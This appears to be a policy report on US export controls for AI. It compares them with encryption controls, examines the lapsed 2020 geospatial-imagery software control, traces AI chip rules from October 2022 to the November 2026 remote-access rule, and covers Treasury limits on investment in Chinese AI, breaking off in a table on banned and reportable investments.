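Encryption still has its own entries on the Commerce Control List, mainly 5A002 for equipment, 5D002 for software and 5E002 for technology. Under the 2000 rule, developers could export freely published source code without review, but had to send the government a copy or the web address. Mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits could move to less restrictive entries after review. Some sellers of stronger products had to report their exports.

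Later rules reduced these duties. A 2008 rule removed some notifications and cut the paperwork by 9 per cent, saving the public about $14,000 a year according to the official estimate in the Federal Register (2008). If that estimate is right, the remaining paperwork cost little. The Bureau of Industry and Security revised the mass-market rules and reporting requirements again in *Encryption Export Controls* (2010). Encryption controls therefore narrowed a great deal without lapsing.

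### Will controls on AI models go the same way?

People who expect controls on AI models to fail often cite encryption. Franceschi-Bicchierai's *From PGP to Mythos* (2026) compares the PGP case with the June 2026 order restricting foreign access to two Anthropic models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, resemble encryption more than centrifuges because they are easy to copy. It recommends controlling hardware instead.

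Foreign competition also supports the comparison. When EFF built its machine, customers could already choose from 281 foreign products containing DES. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. One platform's traffic reflects price and convenience more than capability, but it shows that foreign customers have alternatives.

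The comparison is weaker for models that developers keep on their own servers. Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages, and a competent programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics. Nobody can reproduce a frontier model that way, because training one takes huge numbers of scarce chips. Encryption software also has to run on the user's computer to be of much use, whereas a developer can sell answers from a model without handing over its weights. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) points out that this lets the developer cut off a malicious user at any time. In June 2026, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and withdrew both models from everyone, which Zimmermann could not have done with PGP.

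Like the software companies before them, AI companies have foreign sales to lose, but they are less united against government control. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose export controls on models, report that Anthropic's chief executive endorsed mandatory testing before release and government power to block unsafe models. They also accept that a model with strong hacking abilities could help a hostile actor attack banks and infrastructure. Encryption mostly threatened the government's ability to intercept communications, and it also protected American businesses. Officials may accept higher commercial costs to contain a more direct danger.

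Encryption is therefore a good guide to what happens after a developer publishes a model's weights, but a poor one for the most advanced models that stay on company servers. Controls on those models could last as long as foreign developers lack the chips to match them. Diffie and Landau judged that the encryption controls worked for forty of their fifty years, but few civilians wanted encryption for most of that time, whereas AI models already have hundreds of millions of users.

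## The 2020 control on AI software for analysing satellite imagery

In January 2020 the United States restricted exports of one kind of AI software, which trains a neural network to find objects in satellite images. The law firm Akin Gump described this as the first dual-use control written explicitly for a kind of AI software, in *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020). The control applied only to software that met every part of a detailed technical description, and it lapsed after three years.

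### The order to find emerging technologies

Congress had asked for much broader controls. The Export Control Reform Act of August 2018 ordered the president to set up a regular interagency process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that were essential to national security and not covered by existing controls. The Commerce Department then had to control them, at a minimum by requiring a licence for exports to countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* quotes Edward Royce, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee and expected the bill to close gaps through which AI and advanced semiconductors could reach potential adversaries.

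The act also gave officials reasons for restraint. Under section 1758, they must consider whether foreign countries are developing the technology, how a control would affect American developers, and how well it would limit the technology's spread. They must also invite public comment. They don't have to require a licence for a finished product that a company generally sells to its customers. Commerce can act faster by sending an is-informed letter. In June 2026, officials used the same act to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models.

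In November 2018 BIS asked the public how it should identify emerging technologies. Its notice listed 14 broad categories, including AI and machine learning, biotechnology, robotics, quantum technology, microprocessors and logistics. BIS did not describe the threats that existing controls had failed to address, and Akin Gump thought this encouraged speculation that BIS would restrict whole fields. *New Export Regulations on AI Software Could Signal Narrow Approach* (Flicker, Dayanim and Hutchison, 2020) describes fears that sweeping controls would harm innovation, technology sharing and research. Industry groups urged BIS to keep any controls narrow. By the autumn of 2019, news reports suggested that BIS would restrict particular items rather than the broad categories.

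The controls that followed were few and specific. By 2021 they included single-use chambers for growing biological agents, software for making masks used in advanced chip production, certain digital forensics tools and sub-orbital craft. Several came from decisions the Wassenaar Arrangement had already made. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Published 2023* (2023), a list of its notices, shows that the bureau added four technologies in August 2022 and four marine toxins in January 2023. The bureau also proposed a control on machines that synthesise peptides (short chains of amino acids).

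Critics thought this was far too slow. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, complained that Commerce had not carried out the 2018 law, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*. Some members of Congress argued that the delay also weakened the government's screening of foreign investment, which relies partly on the same lists.

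Cremean defends the agencies, at least on AI software. On her account, they held back because many software controls would have been ineffective, and effectiveness is one factor the act tells them to consider. Congress had in effect ordered BIS to control new technologies while setting a test that many of them would fail.

### A temporary classification

BIS controlled the satellite software through the 0Y521 series rather than the 2018 process. It had created this temporary category in 2012 for items it wanted to control before deciding whether they deserved a permanent entry. The Commerce Department can add an item if the Defense and State departments agree that it gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies a control. The "Y" is a placeholder for a letter that shows the type of item. In 0D521, the "D" means software and the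 "5" means that the United States controls it alone.

Akin Gump suspected that BIS chose this route for speed, because the 2018 act appeared to require a proposal and public comments before any control took effect. The 0D521 rule applied from the day BIS published it. Two years later, BIS nevertheless called the software an "emerging technology" and described the control as consistent with section 1758.

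The category had hardly been used before 2020, and its table held only one item, an epoxy that hides sensitive components from X-ray imaging. Officials usually find candidates when a company asks them to classify a product, and an entry can even be a model number. The description of the satellite software is so specific that it may have begun with one company's product, though BIS did not say so.

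The control was much less narrow geographically. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence for every destination, including close allies, except Canada. Officials would decide applications case by case, and the only licence exception was for certain exports to or by the US government.

Inside the United States, a company needed a licence to show the source code to most foreign employees, even those on work visas who had written the code. The rule did not cover the know-how for developing the software, according to Berkeley Lab's *Issuance of Export Control Regulations Related to a Type of Artificial Intelligence*. Flicker and colleagues point out that the rule also made the software a "critical technology", so a foreign investor seeking control of an American company that developed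 it faced a mandatory government review.

### What the software had to do

The opening words of the entry alone excluded most AI software. They covered only geospatial imagery software "specially designed" to train a deep convolutional neural network to analyse such images and point clouds automatically. A convolutional network learns to recognise visual patterns by passing small filters across an image, and a deep one does this in many layers. A point cloud is a set of points with coordinates, like the set a laser scanner produces when it maps a street.

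Software was "specially designed" if its developers had given it properties peculiarly responsible for the listed function. A general machine-learning toolkit might be able to train a network on satellite images, but Flicker and colleagues read the rule as covering only software developed for that purpose.

The software also had to meet four conditions:

1. **A graphical interface for marking objects.** An analyst had to be able to pick out objects such as vehicles or houses on the screen and extract positive and negative samples, meaning pictures that contain the object and pictures that don't. This left out code that engineers run by typing commands, and training programs that start from images somebody has already labelled.

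2. **Standardised samples.** The software had to adjust the positive samples for scale, colour and rotation, so that a red car facing north and a blue one facing east would look more alike to the network. A program that adjusted only size and colour fell outside. So did one that took the common opposite approach of training on many rotated copies, so that the network learns to cope with the variation.

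3. **Training.** The software had to train a deep convolutional network to detect the object from those samples. This excluded finished detectors that a customer could use but not train, as well as tools for training other kinds of network.

4. **Detection by "rotational pattern".** The software then had to find objects in new images by using the trained network to match the rotational pattern of the samples. A tool that trained the network and left another program to do the searching did not meet this condition.

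Software that did not meet all four conditions was probably not controlled, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. However, separate programs that met all four when working together would probably count, so a company could not avoid the control simply by splitting a product into parts.

The wording was less precise than it looked. BIS did not define "geospatial", and Akin Gump wondered whether it might cover images from self-driving cars, security cameras on buildings or even a phone video with location data. "Rotational pattern" was also unclear. If it only meant recognising the same object from different angles, much image-recognition software might meet the fourth condition, which would then exclude very little. Although the rule was intended for very few products, any exporter whose product came close to the description needed legal advice.

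### Three years and a missed deadline

A 0Y521 entry lasts one year. BIS may extend it twice, for a year each time, if the United States has proposed the same control to the relevant international group. BIS may extend it further only if the under secretary in charge of BIS finds that doing so serves national security or foreign policy, and BIS must publish that decision in the Federal Register. If the entry expires before BIS moves the item elsewhere on the control list, the item becomes EAR99, the classification for unlisted goods.

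The United States sent its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2020, but the members did not formally convene that year because of the pandemic. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021) therefore extended the control to January 2022. Wassenaar's discussions in 2021 were too limited to settle the matter, so the bureau's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended it again, to 6 January 2023. Officials planned to keep trying in 2022, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine that year made agreement at Wassenaar much harder.

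The Bureau of Industry and Security did not extend the control a third time. Its list of 2023 notices, which starts on 17 January, includes neither an extension nor a new entry for the software. In June 2026, the table of temporary entries in *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still gave the January 2023 date, and the supplement's last recorded amendment was the extension of January 2022. Under the regulation's terms, the software became EAR99 on 6 January 2023. The old entry is still in the table, but entries can remain there after they expire, as the one for the epoxy has since its date passed in 2016.

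The control thus lapsed by default, without any announcement that the software had become harmless or too widely available to restrict. American exporters can now send it to most customers without a licence, though embargoes and end-use controls still apply.

### Would a 2026 model meet the description?

Suppose BIS had renewed the entry and an American company wanted to export a general-purpose model in 2026. The model marks every vehicle in a satellite photograph of a port when a user asks it to. The table compares the model with the text of 0D521.

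| What the text requires | The general-purpose model | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Special design for training a convolutional network on geospatial imagery | The developer built it for many tasks, and it is a trained model, not a tool for training one | No |
| An interface for extracting positive and negative samples | The user may upload a picture and circle a truck, but the model needs no set of samples | No |
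| Adjustment of the samples for scale, colour and rotation | There are no samples to adjust | No |
| Training of a network on the samples | The developer finished the training earlier, using other software | No |
| Detection with that network, by rotational pattern | The model finds the vehicles, but without a network trained in the required way | No |

The model matches no part of the control's description, and missing just one part would have been enough to leave it uncontrolled. Yet it does the job the controlled software was meant for, and with less work, because nobody has to mark hundreds of trucks first.

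A company could bring the model closer to the entry's description by adding a screen for marking vehicles in images and training the model further on the marked images. Even then, a transformer model, the design behind most large language models, would not be the convolutional network that the entry describes. A user could also ask a code-writing model for a program with all four features. That program might have needed an export licence under 0D521, even though the model that wrote it would not.

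BIS never explained what specific danger the rule was meant to address. If its aim was to make it harder for foreign armed forces to search satellite images automatically, the rule controlled only one way of doing that. The computer speed limits of the 1990s had the opposite weakness, because they kept covering ordinary desktops. A control on a particular method doesn't expand to ordinary products in this way, but it loses its value when developers find another method.

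If the entry instead covered any software that can find vehicles in satellite images, it would include the general-purpose models that the current description misses, and so restrict all their other uses too. Officials could limit the control to models that pass a demanding test of image analysis, but customers who wanted those models for medicine or accounting would still need licences.

### The case for a narrow rule

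A narrow rule can still do some good. Software that met all four conditions would have let an analyst build a detector for a chosen object without writing code. A foreign buyer who could not get it would have had to assemble the parts and hire people who understood them. That might have delayed a capable military by a few months and a less capable one by much longer. Clusters of ordinary computers were similarly a slower and more awkward substitute for supercomputers. The rule also left most American AI companies unaffected.

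The 0D521 control also let officials examine proposed sales while they tried to persuade other countries to adopt it. It would lapse unless officials renewed it each year, which limited the harm a mistake could do. Congress, by contrast, had made the computer speed limits hard to remove, even after many experts stopped defending them.

No other country had the same control, so its effectiveness depends on whether buyers could get comparable software abroad. Akin Gump urged companies to send BIS evidence on this point. The case for the control was reasonable in 2020, when a buyer who wanted to automate image analysis generally needed a purpose-built tool. It is much weaker when a buyer can ask a general-purpose model to find vehicles in satellite images.

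## AI chips: from the October 2022 rule to the November 2026 rule

In August 2022, a few months before the satellite-imagery rule expired, American officials began to control the hardware that nearly all advanced AI depends on. They sent is-informed letters to the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, requiring licences to sell their fastest AI chips to China. BIS turned the letters into a general rule on 7 October, five days before Sullivan described the policy as a small yard with a high fence.

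The government has revised that rule many times. The table lists the main changes and their status in early December 2026.

| Date | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for fast, well-connected AI chips and for supplies to advanced Chinese chip factories | In force, with a different test for chips |
| October 2023 | New test for chips, and more countries | In force |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made chipmaking tools | In force |
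| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing of AI chips, with three tiers of countries | Unenforced from May 2025, mostly withdrawn in November 2026 |
| January 2025 | Chip factories must presume that advanced chips need a licence | In force, stricter since November 2026 |
| April 2025 | Licence needed to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Reversed in practice from July 2025, when officials agreed to grant licences |
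| September 2025 | Restrictions on listed companies extended to firms they own by half or more | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 sales to China | In force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| March 2026 | Draft rule for worldwide licensing | Never adopted |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres serving Chinese companies, and for five more countries | In force, with comments open until 19 January 2027 |

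### October 2022: chips and factories

The 2022 rule created entry 3A090 on the Commerce Control List for AI chips, and entry 4A090 for computers that contain them. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Officials would normally refuse the licence.

The condition on connection speed aimed the control at training large models. Developers split that work among thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, so slow connections leave the chips idle. Most gaming chips lack fast connections, so the condition also kept the entry narrow.

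BIS also added end-use controls on supercomputers and chip factories in China. A supplier needed a licence for nearly any item under the EAR, listed or not, if it knew the item would help to make advanced chips there. BIS defined advanced chips by technical thresholds, such as logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and newer. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories, even when they supplied no American goods. The foreign direct product rule extended the chip controls to processors made in Taiwan and elsewhere.

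Some of the most important chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands and Japan, and both governments introduced their own controls on them in 2023.

### October 2023: a new test for chips

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule by making two chips for China, the A800 and the H800. They calculated as fast as Nvidia's leading AI chips, the A100 and H100, but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. Selling them was legal, and it showed that a buyer could get most of a controlled chip's usefulness from an uncontrolled one.

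In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now fell under the main part of the entry. Buyers could still have combined many smaller chips that each scored below that limit, so BIS also added performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of only 1,600 is subject to the main control if its density is at least 5.92.

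BIS also created a lower band for less powerful data-centre chips. It covers chips with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could send these to China without a licence if they notified BIS first and it did not object.

The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. Its silicon covers 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6. The table below shows the results of the same calculations for the other chips.

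| Chip | TPP | Connection, in gigabytes a second | Performance density | Controlled by the 2022 test? | Controlled by the 2023 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes, narrowly | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia introduced the H20 after the 2023 rule. It connects to other chips as fast as an H100, but its TPP is 32 points below the minimum for one part of the lower band, and its density is 0.3 below the minimum for the other.

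The new test also applied to some consumer products. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,300 but no fast connection, so the 2023 test covered it but the 2022 test did not. Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China. In the 1990s, officials kept raising the computer limit to keep ordinary desktops out of the controls. Officials have not raised the 4,800 limit since 2022, so the control covers more products each year as chips get faster.

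The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 further countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, mainly because chips might be resold from there. It also covered companies anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid the requirement by taking delivery at a subsidiary in Singapore.

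### December 2024 and January 2025: memory, machines and foundries

An AI chip can calculate only as fast as data reaches it. Designers therefore surround the processor with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that deliver data very quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and Chinese firms that design their own AI chips need it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, issued in December 2024, added this memory to entry 3A090. The test is again based on density, and a stack is controlled if it delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its area. A typical HBM3 stack delivers 819 gigabytes a second from about 110 square millimetres, or roughly 7 per square millimetre. BIS said every stack then in production exceeded the limit. The entry left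 out memory already packaged with a processor, so a Chinese customer could still get it inside an H20.

The same rule extended American law to more foreign chipmaking machines. One new version of the foreign direct product rule covers specified machines going to China and other arms-embargoed countries. Another covers a wider range of machines going to particular companies on the Entity List. BIS added 140 names to that list at the same time. A single chip made with American technology can bring a machine under either version, and almost every modern machine contains one. BIS exempted exports from about thirty countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, but not from South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore. The next day, China restricted exports of several metals to the United States.

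A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, sees a design and a customer's name but may not learn who will finally use the chips. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* made foundries presume that any advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. They can overcome the presumption if, for example, the designer is on an approved list, or a trusted company packages the chip and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). The rule covers many more transactions than it is meant to stop, because makers of phone and car chips have to show that their products are harmless.

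Chinese factories owned by companies from allied countries had been exempt from much of this control regime. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would end the standing permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American tools to their plants in China. It later gave the two companies annual approvals instead.

### The worldwide tiers of January 2025

As American officials restricted chip sales to China, they grew more worried that buyers in other countries would resell chips there. They began with a permissive measure, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), which let data centres that passed a security review receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

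The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was far more ambitious. Published five days before President Biden left office, it required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, but relaxed the requirement depending on the destination. It also controlled the weights of some advanced models.

Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could import chips with few restrictions. Countries under US arms embargoes, including China, could import almost none. Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, was in between. In each of these countries, buyers without special status would have shared an allowance of about 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s at 15,824 TPP each. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, would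 not have counted towards the allowance.

Companies could get much larger amounts by qualifying as validated users. In its published answers to questions about the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed requirements for ownership, personnel and supply chains, and a demanding federal standard for data security. American cloud companies with the most generous status would have had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

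BIS gave companies 120 days to comply. In May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision to protests from industry and American partners and allies. But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

BIS issued three pieces of guidance on the day of the announcement. It advised companies on how to keep advanced chips from being diverted, and it warned that using certain AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei anywhere in the world could violate American rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. It also said that exporters might need a licence to supply a cloud company that trains models for Chinese customers, if they knew the models were for weapons of mass destruction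 or military intelligence. BIS mostly dropped this condition about the models' purpose when it addressed cloud computing again in 2026.

In March 2026 news outlets reported that the Commerce Department had drafted another rule requiring licences for AI chips worldwide. The department did not adopt it, and in November BIS formally removed the worldwide requirement left over from 2025.

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept one worldwide element, the version of the foreign direct product rule that covers advanced chips going to any destination. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore be sold to Germany without a licence, but it is still subject to the EAR, including on resale.

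### The H20, the H200 and the bargain with China

The H20 calculates slowly but has fast memory, which delivers 4 terabytes a second compared with 3.35 for the H100. Memory speed matters especially when a trained model generates text, because the processor has to keep reading the model's weights. By 2025 developers were using far more computing power to run models, including models that reason at length before answering, so the H20 became more valuable even though it was unimpressive for training.

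In April 2025 officials told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or other chips with similar memory or connection speeds. Nvidia warned investors that it might lose $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments. In July the company said officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales to China. During these months BIS widened the control by letter and then narrowed it by granting licences, without changing the control list or the published test.

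The 50 per cent ownership rule of September 2025 widened the controls on users. Until then, a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List was restricted only if it was listed itself or was buying on its parent's behalf. Under the new rule, a company faces the same restrictions as its listed owners if they hold at least half of it, directly or indirectly. BIS adds their shares together, so a firm owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another is restricted, even though neither controls it. Exporters have to investigate ownership, and if they can't establish it they need a licence or an applicable exception.

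China responded with wider controls on rare earths, and the two governments then agreed a truce. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the ownership rule for a year from 10 November 2025. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the latest extension of the suspension, to January 2027, with the same truce. China extended a suspension of its own restrictions on 16 American organisations for two months on almost the same dates, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities for two* (2026). In its notice of the extension, BIS said it had not considered public comments on the rule. It gave no new assessment of the risk from subsidiaries, and that risk presumably remained.

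ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that President Trump also discussed chip purchases with President Xi Jinping in October 2025. In December, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory. Its TPP is more than six times that of the H20, which officials had tried to restrict eight months earlier.

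The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second still needed a licence, but officials began to review applications for them individually instead of presuming refusal. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory speed of about 4,800 gigabytes a second, is well within both limits. AMD's MI325X is just within them, and Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, exceeds the TPP limit.

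The exporter must also show that American customers have enough supply, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Sales of a product to China may not exceed half of its sales to American customers, measured in total TPP. The buyer must have procedures to prevent unauthorised use.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping them, but did not say why or for how long. The 2026 policy remains in force, so the halt does not reflect a change in the law.

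### The rule of 19 November 2026

A Chinese company that can't import advanced chips may be able to rent them in another country. American rules had long allowed this. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR.

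The November rule imposes an end-use control on the chips rather than declaring remote access to be an export. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer chips if it knows they will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. More than 20 countries are under such embargoes, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A company based elsewhere counts if its ultimate parent is in one of these places. The rule therefore covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, but generally not an independent Singapore company with Chinese founders.

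"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the scores of the chips involved, so the threshold can be converted into a number of chips:

- **H100 or H200:** 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 is about 758, so a customer reaches the threshold with roughly 760 chips.
- **B200:** 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 is about 333 chips.

As chips become faster, the limit will correspond to fewer of them. It is also low compared with the most demanding training runs. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, which is typical for training, 760 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second and need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the level at which the 2025 rule would have begun to control model weights. But 760 chips are enough to adapt an existing model or to run one for many users, and the Bureau of Industry and Security wants to restrict running advanced models as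 well as training them.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Data centres are linked if their operator connects them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If a Chinese customer rents 500 H100s at one site and 400 at another, the sites provide about 7.9 million and 6.3 million TPP, both below the limit. If the sites are linked, their total of 14.2 million exceeds the limit and the chips need a licence. Morrison Foerster expect operators to consider separating the computing power that serves such customers from the rest of their networks.

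The control covers AI chips and the computers that contain them, but not separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory. It sets no minimum share of American content, so, according to Morrison Foerster, a foreign company cannot avoid the rule by building a few American chips into a much larger foreign system. Officials will consider licence applications case by case. Under the exemption by use discussed earlier, BIS does not require a licence for commercial recommender systems.

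Data centres already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", because exporters already needed a licence to ship chips to these companies. Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre deals are contestable. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice has good reason to object if officials now treat its past contracts as violations.

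The rule separately requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The 12-million threshold does not apply to this requirement, so even a single chip for a local hospital needs a licence. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter files reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. The exemption makes sense if officials can supervise American companies more closely, but it also gives those companies a commercial advantage.

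The commerce secretary may add countries to the list of five after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS has threatened import restrictions and a lower export-control status for countries that tolerate evasion. Chip designers in the five countries also lose some ways to overcome the presumption that foundries must make about advanced chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web that they had never seen this before. BIS issued the rule before taking public comments. Businesses can still ask it to change the threshold or the definition of linked data centres, but they have to comply in the meantime.

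### Has the yard stayed small?

Triolo and other critics argue that the controls have not stayed narrow. The 2022 controls covered chips with particular speeds and connections, and the factories in China that might make them. By the end of 2026 they also covered memory, some gaming cards, many foreign machines and rented computing power. Suppliers far from China have to investigate their customers' parent companies.

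The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objects on commercial grounds that American chip companies fund research from their sales, and that when they lose Chinese customers, the revenue goes to competitors such as Huawei. Some CSIS authors warn that foreign manufacturers will remove American parts from their products to escape American law. Each extension of the foreign direct product rule gives more manufacturers a reason to do so.

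Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also argues that bans strengthen Chinese chipmakers. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) points out that he has a financial interest in access to a market he has valued at $50 billion. His claim is hard to test because Beijing was already subsidising its chip industry before 2022. Huang accepts that national security requires some limits on sales.

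Defenders reply that the aim has stayed the same and that each rule closed a gap in the previous one. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule for closing loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced*, 2026). Some Democrats also want stricter controls. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of risking national security for profit and asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

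The defenders' account fits much of the record. The 2023 test was aimed at the A800 and H800, the memory control at a part that Chinese chip designers needed, and the remote-access rule at the renting of chips. If the government had left those gaps open, its control would have stayed narrow but achieved little.

The idea that the aim never changed fits the worldwide tiers less well. The tiers would have restricted purchases by Poland and Switzerland, partly to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and among its closest partners. That aim is broader than keeping chips from China. The H20 and H200 decisions fit even less well. Officials approved sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20 they had recently restricted, in return for a share of the proceeds and during trade negotiations.

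Even where the aim stayed the same, it set no clear limit on the controls. Sullivan had said in September 2022 that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. A developer can easily replace one fast chip with several slower ones, or rent chips instead of owning them. A government that wants to limit a rival's total computing power will therefore keep finding new things to control, even if it never adds a new purpose. The critics are right that the controls grew in scope, though the defenders can reasonably say that narrower rules would have failed.

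How narrow the control looks also depends on the buyer. A German hospital can buy an H100 without a licence, as it could in 2022, but a Chinese hospital has needed a licence since 2022 to buy even one chip for reading X-rays, because the control has always covered medicine as well as weapons research. Yet under the November rule, the same Chinese hospital could rent 700 H100s in Malaysia without triggering the new licence requirement.

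## US investment in Chinese AI: a rule written by sector and end use

Chip controls limit what Chinese companies can buy or rent. In August 2023 the Biden administration also began to limit which Chinese companies Americans could fund. Officials were worried about both the money and the "intangible benefits" that, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), often come with American investment and help companies succeed. For example, a well-known venture capital firm can introduce a start-up to customers and engineers, and its name attracts other investors.

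President Biden set out the policy in Executive Order 14105, *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023). The order named three sectors (semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information technologies, and AI) and one country of concern, China, including Hong Kong and Macau. It let the Treasury limit its restrictions to certain end uses within a sector. The Treasury's rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), took effect on 2 January 2025.

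The rule bans some investments and requires Americans to report others to the Treasury within 30 days of completing them. Investors must investigate the Chinese company and decide for themselves whether the deal is banned, reportable or unrestricted, whereas exporters apply for a licence. Nearly all covered quantum deals are banned, according to the law firm WilmerHale's alert *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). In the other two sectors, how a deal is treated depends on what the company makes.

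### What the rule counts as AI

The definition of an AI system is very broad. AGORA's *Outbound Investment Security Rule (U.S. Treasury)*, a plain-text copy of the regulations, gives it in two parts:

1. A machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It must take in data about those environments, turn the data into a model through automated analysis, and use the model to reach a classification, prediction, recommendation or decision.
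2. Any data system, software, hardware, application, tool or utility that works wholly or partly by using such a system.

A spam filter meets the first part, and a phone that runs a spam filter meets the second. The rule is narrow only because a company's AI system must also meet one of the tests in the table.

| Test | Investment banned | Investment reportable |
|---|---|---|
| Military use, such as weapons targeting, combat simulation or weapons design | The system is designed exclusively for this use, or its developer intends it for this use | The system is designed for this use, but not exclusively, and its developer does not intend it for this use |
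| Government intelligence or mass surveillance | Same as above | Same as above |
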